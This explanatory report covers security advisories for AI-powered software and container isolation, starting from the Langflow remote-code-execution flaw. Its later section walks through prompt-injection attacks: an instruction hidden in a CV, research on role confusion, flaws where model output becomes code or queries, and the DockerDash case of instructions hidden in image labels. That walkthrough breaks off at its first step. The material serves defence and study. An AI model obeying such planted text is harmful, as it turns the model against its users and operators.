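# Security bugs in AI-powered software and what container isolation does to limit them

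## What are security advisories, AI-powered software and containers?

AI-powered software is ordinary software that contains a language model. Examples include a chat page, a tool for building customer-service bots, and a program that writes and runs code. The model is a large file of numbers. The code around it accepts requests from the network, stores passwords, opens files and starts other programs, and it has bugs like any other code. A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker read, change or disable something without permission. When a product's maintainers learn of one, they normally publish a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Many operators also run AI-powered software inside containers, which restrict what a program can see of the machine it runs on, in the hope that a break-in won't spread beyond the container.

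### How a flaw becomes a public record

Langflow is a popular open-source tool for assembling AI applications, called flows, from blocks on a screen. Users can make a flow public, which lets anyone with the link chat with it without logging in. A security researcher reading Langflow's source code noticed that the part of the server that runs public flows also accepted a replacement flow from the visitor. Flows contain Python code, and the server ran whatever code it received, so a stranger could run commands on it over a network. This is known as remote code execution. According to the researcher's account, HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017 Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow's Public Flow Endpoint Explained*, the attacker needed only the identifier of a public flow, which shared chatbot links reveal. Under Langflow's default settings, the attacker didn't need an existing public flow, because a visitor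 could obtain administrator rights and create one.

The researcher reported the flaw privately on 25 February 2026 through GitHub, the site that hosts Langflow's code. A private report gives maintainers time to write a fix before attackers read about the problem. The Langflow team acknowledged the report on 10 March, after a couple of reminders, and merged a fix the same day. With the fix, the server no longer accepts flows from visitors and runs only the stored version. The team then closed the advisory without publishing it. The researcher objected that, without publication, the flaw would have no public identifier, users would get no automatic alerts and other projects could not track the issue. The team published the advisory on 16 March.

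GitHub assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-33017 the next day. A CVE is the public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that authorised organisations assign these identifiers, including software vendors, open-source projects and research groups. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme and publishes the records. The identifier matters here because Langflow had already had a very similar flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in another part of the server. Its developers had fixed that one by requiring a login, but they could not do the same for the new flaw without breaking public flows. MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) expressly distinguishes the two flaws.

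The advisory also has its own identifier, GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx. A GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) is a record in GitHub's advisory database that may or may not have a CVE. Each record lists the affected package, the range of vulnerable versions, the first fixed version and a severity level. GitHub reviews some records by hand and imports others automatically from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government list of all CVEs. Only the reviewed records trigger alerts from Dependabot, the GitHub service that warns developers when a package they depend on has a known flaw.

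Neither kind of record has a field for whether a language model played any part. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) had to sort 133 packages by hand, using the packages' documentation, to find out which GitHub advisories concerned language-model software. The Langflow case is simple because the attack doesn't need a model.

The record also classifies the flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, the standard catalogue of weakness types. MITRE created the list in 2006, and it has grown to nearly 1,000 entries. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE number identifies one instance of it in one product. Langflow's flaw has three CWE numbers, two for running code that an outsider supplied and one for missing authentication on a critical function. Developers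 can learn from a CWE number what kind of mistake to look for, but not how bad the result was or how an attacker reached the flaw. For example, Shifat and colleagues describe a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing library, that its advisory correctly labels as code injection. The label doesn't show that the attack ran through prompt templates and text that the model generated.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists two scores for Langflow's flaw: 9.3 from GitHub under CVSS version 4.0 and 9.8 from the NVD under version 3.1. Both scores are based on much the same ratings. An attacker could reach the flaw over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by a user, and could then read, change or disable nearly everything on the server. GitHub's score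 also includes a rating for harm to systems beyond the server, which is "low". That rating may understate the harm for some operators, because Langflow servers often hold the keys to databases and cloud accounts, and a general score cannot reflect what a particular operator has connected.

A CVSS score also doesn't predict whether attackers will exploit a flaw. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US standards agency that maintains the NVD, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 1 June 2026, its estimate for the Langflow flaw was about 24%, even though CISA had confirmed more than two months earlier that attackers were using it. That was still higher than the estimate for 96% of all scored vulnerabilities.

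Fewer CVEs are getting a second severity score. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would stop routinely scoring CVEs that the filing organisation had already scored, and would add details only to the CVEs it considers most important. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST's staff could not keep up.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists only flaws that attackers are known to have used or tried to use. An entry needs a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots, the decoy machines that researchers set up to attract intruders. It does not count scanning, security research or the publication of working attack code. A listing therefore shows that somebody tried to use the flaw in a real attack, but not how often or whether they succeeded. Attackers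 may also be using flaws that are not listed, since a flaw without a CVE cannot be included. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, KEV status is one of four factors that determine how quickly US federal agencies must patch a flaw. The others are whether the machine faces the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them.

Most operators act on the "fixed in" line of an advisory, which can be wrong for weeks. CISA added the Langflow flaw on 25 March and gave agencies until 8 April. The next day, *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) showed that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable, although Langflow's release notes, the NVD and GitHub's database all listed it as fixed. The two researchers, from the security company JFrog, could not find the repair in its code, and the public attack worked when they ran it.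 Only the maintainers' own advisory gave the right version, 1.9.0, which had not yet been officially released. It came out on 14 April, according to the security firm Penligent, six days after the federal deadline. Until then, the JFrog researchers advised people to uninstall Langflow and use an unfinished development build instead. GitHub's database soon had the correct range, but the NVD's entry, in the copy that GCVE holds, still treated 1.8.2 as safe when NIST last modified it on 21 May.

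### The layers of AI software

Langflow is one of several layers in AI-powered software. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot about a contract. The chat front end, the page in the browser, sends the question to a workflow builder such as Langflow, which looks up the contract and adds its text to the question. An AI gateway then chooses a model and forwards the request either to an outside provider such as OpenAI or to an inference engine, which loads a model and computes the answer on the company's own machines. If the employee also wants the chatbot to do something, the request involves an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data sources.

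| Layer | Example | What it holds that an attacker would want |
|---|---|---|
| Chat front end | Open WebUI | Accounts, past conversations, uploaded documents |
| Workflow builder | Langflow | Passwords and keys for every connected service; a built-in means of running code |
| AI gateway | LiteLLM | Keys to several model providers, which let a thief run up charges on the owner's account |
| Inference engine | vLLM | Costly graphics processors, the model files, the text of every request |
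| Agent with tools | Claude Code | The user's files, command line and logins |

In practice, a hobbyist may run only an inference engine and a chat page, and some products combine two layers. But attackers have similar reasons to target all of these programs, which collect credentials because they connect a model to other things. In the Langflow case, according to HackerNoon, an intruder could read the server's settings alone and get keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers, database passwords, cloud access tokens and the addresses of internal services. The security company Horizon3.ai warns in *H3-2025-0025*, its notice on the earlier Langflow flaw, that whoever takes over the server can reach any data source connected to it.

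Security bugs can do more damage in agents because agents are of little use without broad permissions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, a proposal for confining agents, point out that an agent often needs to read files, use the network and run programs, so every permission an operator withholds for safety also makes the agent worse at its job.

### What a container is

A container begins as an image, a read-only package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, often including most of a small Linux system. Docker is the best-known tool for building and running images. To start a container, Docker adds a writable layer on top of the image, connects a network interface and launches the program. Deleting the container also deletes anything the program wrote to that layer.

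A running container is an ordinary process on the host, the machine whose operating system runs the container. The host's kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files, devices and the network for every program, and it makes the process seem to have a computer to itself. Namespaces limit what the process can see by giving it its own file tree, list of processes and network addresses. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Red Hat's *What is Docker?* says Docker uses these two features to keep processes apart.

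Two more controls limit what the process may do. Linux divides the powers of root, its administrator account, into separate permissions called capabilities, such as permission to reconfigure the network or load new code into the kernel. Docker gives a container only some of them. Docker also filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, send data or do anything else outside its own memory. The default filter blocks a number of calls that ordinary programs rarely need.

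A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the simulation. A container shares the host's kernel and sends its system calls directly to it. This makes containers light and quick to start, but Lu and colleagues point out that any vulnerability in the shared kernel exposes the host.

A background program called the Docker daemon creates, starts and stops the containers. It normally runs as root. Users control it through a socket, a special file that lets programs on one machine exchange messages. Anyone who can write to the Docker socket can make the daemon start a container with access to the host's whole disk, so write access to the socket amounts to control of the host.

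Operators also make openings in a container on purpose, since a fully sealed one could do no useful work. A mounted folder is a folder on the host that also appears inside the container. It might hold model files, a company's documents or a programmer's source code, and the program inside can change its contents unless the operator makes it read-only. A published port links a port on the host to one in the container, so other machines can reach the service. By default, a container can connect to outside networks through the host without a published port.

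AI software suits this kind of packaging especially well. Running a model requires a particular version of Python, a machine-learning library such as PyTorch and the chip maker's libraries for the graphics processor (GPU). A mismatch between any two of these can break the installation. An image contains a combination that the developers have already tested, so users can often install the software with one command. NVIDIA supplies an add-on for Docker that makes the host's GPU and its driver available inside the container, so users don't have to sacrifice speed.

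Engelberg and Ouzan note that Langflow often runs in containers, on rented cloud servers or under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. In March 2026, when version 1.8.2 was still thought to be safe, users asked for a Docker image of it, and one appeared shortly afterwards. The researchers tried the public attack on the official image, and it worked just as it had on a plain installation. This was because an image copies a program along with its bugs, not because Docker had failed. But the attacker's commands now ran inside a container, where they could use any secrets, folders and network connections the operator had made available to it. This report examines what goes wrong in AI-powered software and how far containers limit the damage.

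## What kinds of bugs do the advisories report, and how fast are they growing?

Langflow's flaw, which lets strangers run code on its server, is typical of what advisories for AI-powered software report. Most of them describe mistakes that programmers were making long before language models. The number of these advisories has risen steeply since 2025, though the size of the increase depends on what counts as AI software. Much of the increase comes from people searching harder for bugs, often with AI.

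### Old weaknesses in new software

Advisories have no field for AI, so Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's database for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. The most common CWE weakness type was code injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as code, with 24 advisories. Command injection, in which the text ends up inside a command to another program, had 22. Unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data in a way that lets the data run code, also had 22. Cross-site scripting, which plants an attacker's code in a page that other users open, had 19. Path traversal, which uses a crafted file name to get out of the permitted folder, had 18.

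The order depends partly on how the CWE catalogue divides mistakes. Injection into operating-system commands has a separate number, with another 19 advisories. Combined, command injection could account for as many as 41 advisories, which would put it well ahead, though some advisories may carry both numbers.

About two-thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical, and about a fifth had no fix when the data was collected. The keyword search misses advisories that never mention a language model. It also picked up 35 for packages that have little to do with one, such as the content-management system Directus, and the CWE counts include all 35.

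Shifat and colleagues found no weakness type specific to language-model software. Their method was unlikely to find one, because anyone filing an advisory must choose a type from the existing CWE catalogue or leave the field empty. In *Security in the Wild*, a study of 50 advisories published up to June 2025, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu found the field empty in 15 of the 29 advisories for inference engines. They think the catalogue, designed for web and system software, fits some of these flaws badly. For example, an engine may save its work on the start of one prompt and reuse it for a later prompt that starts the same way. The later answer then arrives sooner, which can reveal what another user asked.

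The unlabelled flaws included timing leaks, which programmers have dealt with for decades and which have an entry in the CWE catalogue. Some of the others were plain memory errors that nobody had classified. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also conclude that AI software has brought no entirely new class of vulnerability.

### How attackers reach the flaws

CWE numbers don't describe how an attacker reaches a flaw, so Shifat and colleagues used the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025, a list of risks that arise when a program relies on a language model. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 advisories, drawn at random from the 260 that affected language-model packages or tools that often support them. An advisory could get several labels.

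| OWASP category | What it covers | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Weaknesses in the models, data, tools or libraries that an application depends on | 44 |
| Excessive agency | A model with more permissions or independence than is safe | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Text that makes a model act against its user or operator | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of personal or confidential data | 17 |
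| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts resources or runs up costs | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Use of a model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data to change a model's behaviour | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes that help a model look up documents | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of sensitive instructions that the operator gave the model | 0 |
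| Misinformation | False answers that look credible | 0 |

The supply-chain figure is less informative than it looks because GitHub's advisories mostly concern packages that other developers build on, and nearly any flaw in such a package can count as a supply-chain risk. The 44 advisories in this category involved 37 different CWE types, from command injection to missing login checks.

The labels are more useful in combination, and 37 of the 100 advisories had more than one. Of the 18 prompt-injection advisories, 10 also involved improper output handling, 10 involved excessive agency, and 7 involved both. In one of these cases, an attacker's text influenced the input a model gave to a tool, and the software passed that input unchecked to a function that runs commands.

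The two researchers mostly agreed on the labels before they compared notes, so the labels don't depend much on one person's judgement. The sample is small, though, and with another 100 advisories, excessive agency could easily have ranked behind prompt injection. The zeros probably reflect reporting habits, since people who get a false answer from a chatbot seldom file a security advisory about it.

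### Web flaws in applications, crashes in engines

The mix of flaws also varies by layer. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues compared applications, such as chat front ends, with inference engines. They started with 89 popular open-source applications, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), but all 21 application advisories came from ten of them. The 29 engine advisories came from three projects, and 18 of them were for vLLM.

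| | Applications | Inference engines |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 21 | 29 |
| Most common flaws | Server-side request forgery (6), stored cross-site scripting (5) | Denial of service (10), remote code execution (7) |
| Median time to fix | 41 days | 398.5 days |
| Average time to fix | 234 days | 504 days |
| Longest time to fix | 819 days | 2,340 days |

AI applications have the same kinds of flaws as ordinary websites. One is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, which may be an internal service that outsiders can't reach. AI applications are prone to it because they often fetch web pages to add to a prompt.

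Engines have to process large, complicated inputs quickly. A denial-of-service flaw lets an attacker crash or overload the engine, for example by sending a malformed request. llama.cpp, written in C++ for speed, also had memory errors, in which a wrong length or index can make the program read or overwrite unrelated data. Five of the engine flaws involved unsafe deserialisation.

The engines' long times to fix run from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of the fixed one, so they include the time when nobody knew about the flaw and don't measure how quickly the maintainers responded. The Langflow team, for example, released its fix 48 days after the researcher's private report, but the flaw had been in the code for longer.

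Advisories often don't include when a flaw began. One may list every version before 1.1.0 as affected because nobody checked which release introduced the bug. In such cases, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues assumed that the flaw had existed since the project's first public release. This assumption can only lengthen the measured interval between a flaw's introduction and its fix. If a project was first released in January 2023, and a bug introduced in December 2024 was fixed in January 2025, the assumption turns an interval of about a month into two years. The researchers applied it to 5 of the application flaws and 14 of the engine flaws. Those 14 are about half of all the engine flaws, so the assumption can shift even the median.

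The longest interval in the table, 2,340 days, probably comes from this assumption. llama.cpp and vLLM both date from 2023, so the interval must belong to the third project, Amazon's SageMaker Python SDK, a toolkit for training and running models on Amazon's cloud. The SDK was first released in December 2017, and 2,340 days after that is May 2024. The flaw's recorded age is therefore probably the project's age when the flaw was fixed.

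The figures also don't show that AI projects are unusually slow. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues cite an average of about 40 days for open-source projects on GitHub, about two years for the browser Chromium, and about seven years for the encryption library OpenSSL. Differences that large suggest that the underlying studies measured different things.

Four of the 50 flaws had no fix, and all four were rated high or critical in severity. vLLM's maintainers decided that one of them didn't need a patch because attackers could exploit it only in an uncommon set-up or in an old version of the engine that no longer ran by default.

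### Missing permission checks

By 2026 many of the advisories concerned the simpler question of who is allowed to do what. Costa, in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, analysed all 1,352 advisories that GitHub reviewed for Python packages and published between January and June 2026. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database and so has an interest in the result, but Costa gives the numbers in enough detail for others to test them.

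AI tools accounted for 347 of the advisories. Path traversal and missing authorisation (no check on what a user may do) each made up 12% of their flaws. Another 9% let users reach other people's data by changing an identifier in a request. Missing authentication (no check on who a user is) and code injection each made up 8%. In web applications and frameworks, the most common flaw was cross-site scripting, at 15%.

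Some of these permission flaws are minor. The security company Kaspersky's quarterly review, *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, describes one in Open WebUI, the chat front end. The server treated pinning a message as a read operation and checked only whether the user could view the channel, so users with read-only access could pin or unpin messages for everyone. Open WebUI had 78 advisories in the half-year, more than any other Python package, and according to Costa all of them list a fixed version.

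Overall, 71% of the AI advisories were rated high or critical in severity, compared with 45% of other Python advisories. The AI advisories' share of all Python advisories rose from 16% in January to 34% in June.

One project strongly affects both figures. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had 120 of the 347 AI advisories, 38 of which appeared on 18 June. Several reports trace a flaw through the code line by line in the same style. Costa infers that someone audited the project systematically, but could not tell whether they used AI. PraisonAI's maintainers have fixed all 120 flaws.

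Costa repeated the count without PraisonAI. AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects, so one audit does not explain the growth. PraisonAI does, however, account for most of the increase in AI tools' share of Python advisories. If AI tools had 34% of June's advisories and PraisonAI had at least 38, then AI tools had at least 85 and Python packages as a whole had about 250. Excluding PraisonAI leaves 47 AI advisories among roughly 212, so the AI share rose from about 16% to at most 22%. The June share would be lower if PraisonAI had more than 38 advisories.

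The difference in severity is more robust. Leaving out PraisonAI, where 83% of advisories were high or critical, lowers the share for AI packages from 71% to about 65%, still far above the 45% for other packages. To see whether the numbers came from poor-quality reports, Costa also checked 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most entries. Of these, 96% listed a fixed version, and all had a substantial technical description.

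### What counts as an AI vulnerability

Python packages are a fairly clear group, but counts across all software depend on what is classed as AI, so their totals differ widely. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues filtered 330,239 CVEs by keyword and then had a language model check the matches. They found 6,086 AI vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025. The 2025 total was 2,130, up 34.6% from 2024, while CVEs overall grew by 17.9%.

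However, 51.4% of the 6,086 fall under "GPU and AI hardware", which includes NVIDIA's drivers and their software libraries. Many people would not call a bug in a graphics driver an AI vulnerability, since these drivers also run games and design software. Tools and applications for language models, such as Langflow, make up only 20.4%. But their CVE count grew much faster, from 419 in 2024 to 756 in 2025, a rise of 80%. The broad count therefore gives a higher total but a lower growth rate than the narrow one.

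A single CVE can also belong to several categories in this count, so the category counts add up to 8,204, more than the number of CVEs. The ranking of weakness types, led by cross-site scripting, is based on the 664 CVEs that had a CWE number, about 11% of the total.

Bugs are just as hard to count when the topic is narrow. Girnus and colleagues found 95 CVEs from 2025 that involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE database over a slightly longer period, January 2025 to February 2026, and found 24. The search returned 119 records. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108, but in 72 of these "MCP" meant something else, such as a chip package or part of an industrial control system. The researchers dropped those, then eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete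 or unconfirmed.

Even without those last two steps, He and colleagues would have had only 36, far fewer than Trend Micro's 95. Either their search missed flaws whose records don't use the protocol's name, or Trend Micro's language model included unrelated ones. Injection flaws are prominent in both counts, and He and colleagues trace 18 of their 24 cases to software that passed on input without checking it properly.

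The strictest definition includes only flaws that an attacker cannot exploit without a language model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) began with 2,888 records for AI projects and found 41 such flaws.

The most recent totals come from Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), which covers flaws in language models, AI tools and plugins. Kaspersky counted 935 in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the added flaws were less severe. Critical flaws increased almost fivefold, to 119, but their share of the total fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth.

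### More bugs or more searching?

An advisory appears when someone finds a flaw and reports it, so the number of advisories can rise even if the software gets no worse. In Girnus and colleagues' data, for example, AI vulnerabilities rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning library.

The clearest recent case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer and take instructions through messaging apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that started within days of the program's relaunch, as its popularity surged. Another 150 followed in the second half of February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first group. A further 247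 followed by mid-April.

Some of these advisories share a single cause. OpenClaw decided whether a command was safe by examining its text, but the same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding new ones that got past the check. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute most of the 77 advisories for this part of the program to the assumption that a command's text shows whether it is safe. A different design could have prevented most of them. The number of advisories thus depends as much on how researchers divide up their reports as on how many mistakes the developers made.

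OpenClaw, however, is evidence of new bugs, because its developers first released it in November 2025 and its flaws can't have been in old code for years. The same is true to a lesser degree of much other AI software. People are writing a lot of it quickly and giving it broad permissions. Kaspersky adds that developers now use AI to write code of varying quality, which may add more flaws to software of every kind.

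Advisory counts are rising almost everywhere, so new AI products cannot explain the whole increase. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the three previous years. OpenClaw had the most, with 629, but that is only 6% of the total.

The best evidence that people are searching more for bugs comes from established software. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracked CVEs of high or critical severity reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and the Linux project. In July 2026 these organisations published about 2,500, five times the highest monthly figure before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Products as old as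 Windows and Firefox are very unlikely to have become five times as faulty in a few months. Epoch AI cautions that some of the jump may come from greater interest in looking for bugs rather than better tools, but either way most of the flaws were already there.

The number of bugs found with AI is hard to determine because people who report bugs don't have to disclose how they found them. The security company VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web, and attackers are known to have used 14 of them. The true number of AI-assisted finds is probably much higher.

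*Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a forecast summary from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, lists two administrative causes of the increase in addition to AI-assisted discovery. The organisations that assign CVEs have been clearing their backlogs, and more projects publish advisories through GitHub. The forecasters' main point is that more vulnerabilities need not mean more risk. When a researcher finds a flaw and a developer fixes it, attackers have one fewer to exploit, provided that operators install the update.

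Both explanations hold for AI software. Its advisories grew faster than those for other software in Trend Micro's 2025 data and, by a smaller margin, in the 2026 Python data with PraisonAI excluded. Researchers have good reason to look for bugs in these products, which are new and popular and which few people had examined before. None of these counts can show how much of the difference comes from that attention and how much from careless programming. That would require knowing when each flaw entered the code, which the advisories seldom include, and how much code there was, which they never include.

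### Gaps in the records

The databases also distort the counts. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 288,604 advisories and found that GitHub had reviewed only 8.2%. Most of the others concern software outside the package systems that GitHub covers, which include those for Python and JavaScript but not C or C++. A study that relies on reviewed advisories can therefore miss an engine like llama.cpp. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found nine flaws in llama.cpp because they looked at each project's own security page.

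Counts for the most recent months are also likely to be incomplete, because reviews take time. After June 2022, the median wait between the release of a fix and GitHub's review was 2 days if the project had published its own advisory on GitHub, and 28 days if the information came through the NVD. The current surge in reports makes this worse. In May 2026 GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories, more than five times its usual monthly number, but still couldn't keep up, according to its article *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*. Private reports from researchers grew from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 by May, according to a summary by the security vendor Aviatrix.

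Changes in how a database works can reverse the apparent trend. GitHub's reviews of newly reported flaws rose by 19% in 2025, but the total number of advisories it reviewed fell from about 5,200 in 2024 to 4,100. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* explains that in earlier years its staff had also been reviewing old vulnerabilities from before the database existed, and by 2025 they had few left.

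Dates can also mislead. Many of the source records for the MCP flaws that He and colleagues collected gave only a year, and the researchers' software recorded each of these as 1 January of that year. As a result, more than half of the flaws appear to date from January 2025.

Whole groups of products are also largely missing. The studies based on GitHub cover open-source software, so they provide little information about commercial AI services. Girnus and colleagues suspect that Western databases also under-report Chinese products. Of 35 AI flaws that researchers submitted to Trend Micro's bug-buying programme, eight were in software from the Chinese company Tencent.

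In Costa's data, 69 of the 347 AI advisories (20%) had no CVE number, compared with 10% of the other advisories. Scanners that rely on CVE numbers or the NVD will miss flaws without a CVE number.

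## How can text that a model reads become an attack?

Attackers could exploit most of the flaws in these advisories even if the product contained no language model. The attacker sends a request to a server, and the server's code mishandles it. In a smaller group, the attack goes through the model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or the description of a software package, and the model's output then causes another part of the product to do harm.

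### From text to action

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. The software sends the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The model receives everything as a single run of text and may follow the candidate's instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

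Here the output is only a score, so the worst result is an undeserved interview. The damage can be much greater when software acts on the output automatically, for example by running it as code or using it to choose a tool. The attacker's text enters the prompt, the model's output changes, and the surrounding program acts on that output. Developers can write exact rules for what enters the prompt and what the program may do, but they can only make a bad output from the model less likely.

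SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the surname apart so that the database never runs the surname as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that calculation inherently separates instructions from data.

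Chat software wraps each passage in tags that show whether it came from the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser. The tags are meant to help the model take instructions from the user but not from a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how well they work. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. The training passages were identical apart from their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers then tried passages whose style didn't match their tags, the results mostly followed the style, so a command on a web page that sounded like a user's request registered as the user's.

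The size of this mismatch predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, removing the imitated style from an attack while keeping its meaning sharply reduced its success. This suggests the style itself causes the confusion.

### Flaws that need a model

Ma and colleagues call a flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if an attack on it has to involve a language model. CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in the widely used language-model library Transformers, does not meet this definition. It is an ordinary unsafe deserialisation bug that lets a crafted model file run code while the library loads it, before the model has produced any text.

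Ma and colleagues confirmed 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws among their 2,888 records, or 1.4%. Five researchers checked the records by hand and traced how each attack worked. Another 75 flaws affected language-model software but didn't need a model, and the researchers judged the other 2,772 unrelated to language models. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 flaws, only 11 needed a model.

These shares probably understate the problem in current products. The records come from 230 open-source projects listed on Huntr, a site that pays for bug reports, and some of those projects are general computing libraries. The data also ends in 2025, and the researchers left unclear cases out of their count of 41. Shifat and colleagues linked 18 of their 100 advisories to prompt injection.

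The 41 flaws fall into five types, according to what the program did with the model's output.

| Type | Flaws | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 20 | CVE-2025-46725 in Langroid, a framework for building agents | Langroid evaluated a table calculation written by the model, which could contain commands |
| Generated queries | 7 | CVE-2024-12911 in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data | The database ran whatever SQL the model wrote, including a command that creates files |
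| Tool actions | 7 | CVE-2025-5273 in mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP server that converts files to text | A crafted prompt could make the model use a file-reading tool on any file on the machine |
| Rendered output | 4 | CVE-2024-3402 in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat page | The page displayed HTML from the model without removing scripts |
| Parsed output | 3 | CVE-2025-9141 in vLLM, the inference engine | The code that interprets a model's tool requests could run part of a request as a program |

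About two-thirds of the 41 have a CWE number for some form of injection, but as with the spacy-llm flaw, that number doesn't show that a model was involved.

Just over half of the 41 flaws (51.2%) were rated critical. That share is higher than in the comparison groups, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap. The abstract puts it at 15.5 percentage points over other flaws in language-model software and 30.3 points over conventional software flaws, while the body puts it at 28.8 and 35.1 points. A high share is to be expected because nearly half of the flaws let an attacker run code, and such flaws tend to score high regardless of who wrote the code. A comparison with other code-execution flaws would show whether the model affects severity.

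Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could repair the flaws, pairing five repair agents with four models. A repair counted only if the patched program blocked every test attack and still worked normally. On average, the 20 pairings repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, compared with about 36.6% of the other flaws in language-model software. The paper's introduction presents this 10.8-point difference as the gap with conventional flaws, but the detailed results put that gap at 15.5 points.

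Some of the difference may come from the mix of flaws in each group. When the researchers adjusted for programming language, severity or year of disclosure one at a time, the odds of a successful repair were a little under 60% of those for the comparison group. Adjusting for all the factors together raised this to 78%, and the paper doesn't report whether the remaining gap could be due to chance.

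A check is more reliable at the point where the model's output takes effect, because it doesn't have to anticipate every wording. In a failed repair of the LlamaIndex flaw, one agent blocked queries containing certain dangerous words, which also stopped harmless queries with "attach" in a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that refuses the dangerous action however the query is worded. In ChuanhuChatGPT, an agent cleaned the HTML on one route to the screen and missed another, while the developers cleaned it at the point of display. OpenClaw's developers had the same trouble as the agents when they tried to judge commands by their text.

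### DockerDash

A flaw in Docker's AI assistant shows how several missing checks can combine. Docker images carry labels, short notes such as a version number or a description of the contents. Docker doesn't run these labels as code, but Ask Gordon, an assistant built into Docker Desktop and Docker's command-line tools, reads them when a user asks about an image. Docker's *Meet Gordon* explains that the assistant's main part runs on Docker's servers, while a program on the user's machine gives it access to local files. An MCP gateway passes Gordon's requests to the tools it uses.

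The security company Noma found that an attacker could publish an image with instructions hidden in a label. The Hacker News describes how the attack would proceed once someone asked Ask Gordon about the image:

1. Ask Gordon read the labels along with the rest of the image's description. Nothing marked them as text from a stranger or kept the model from treating them as instructions.
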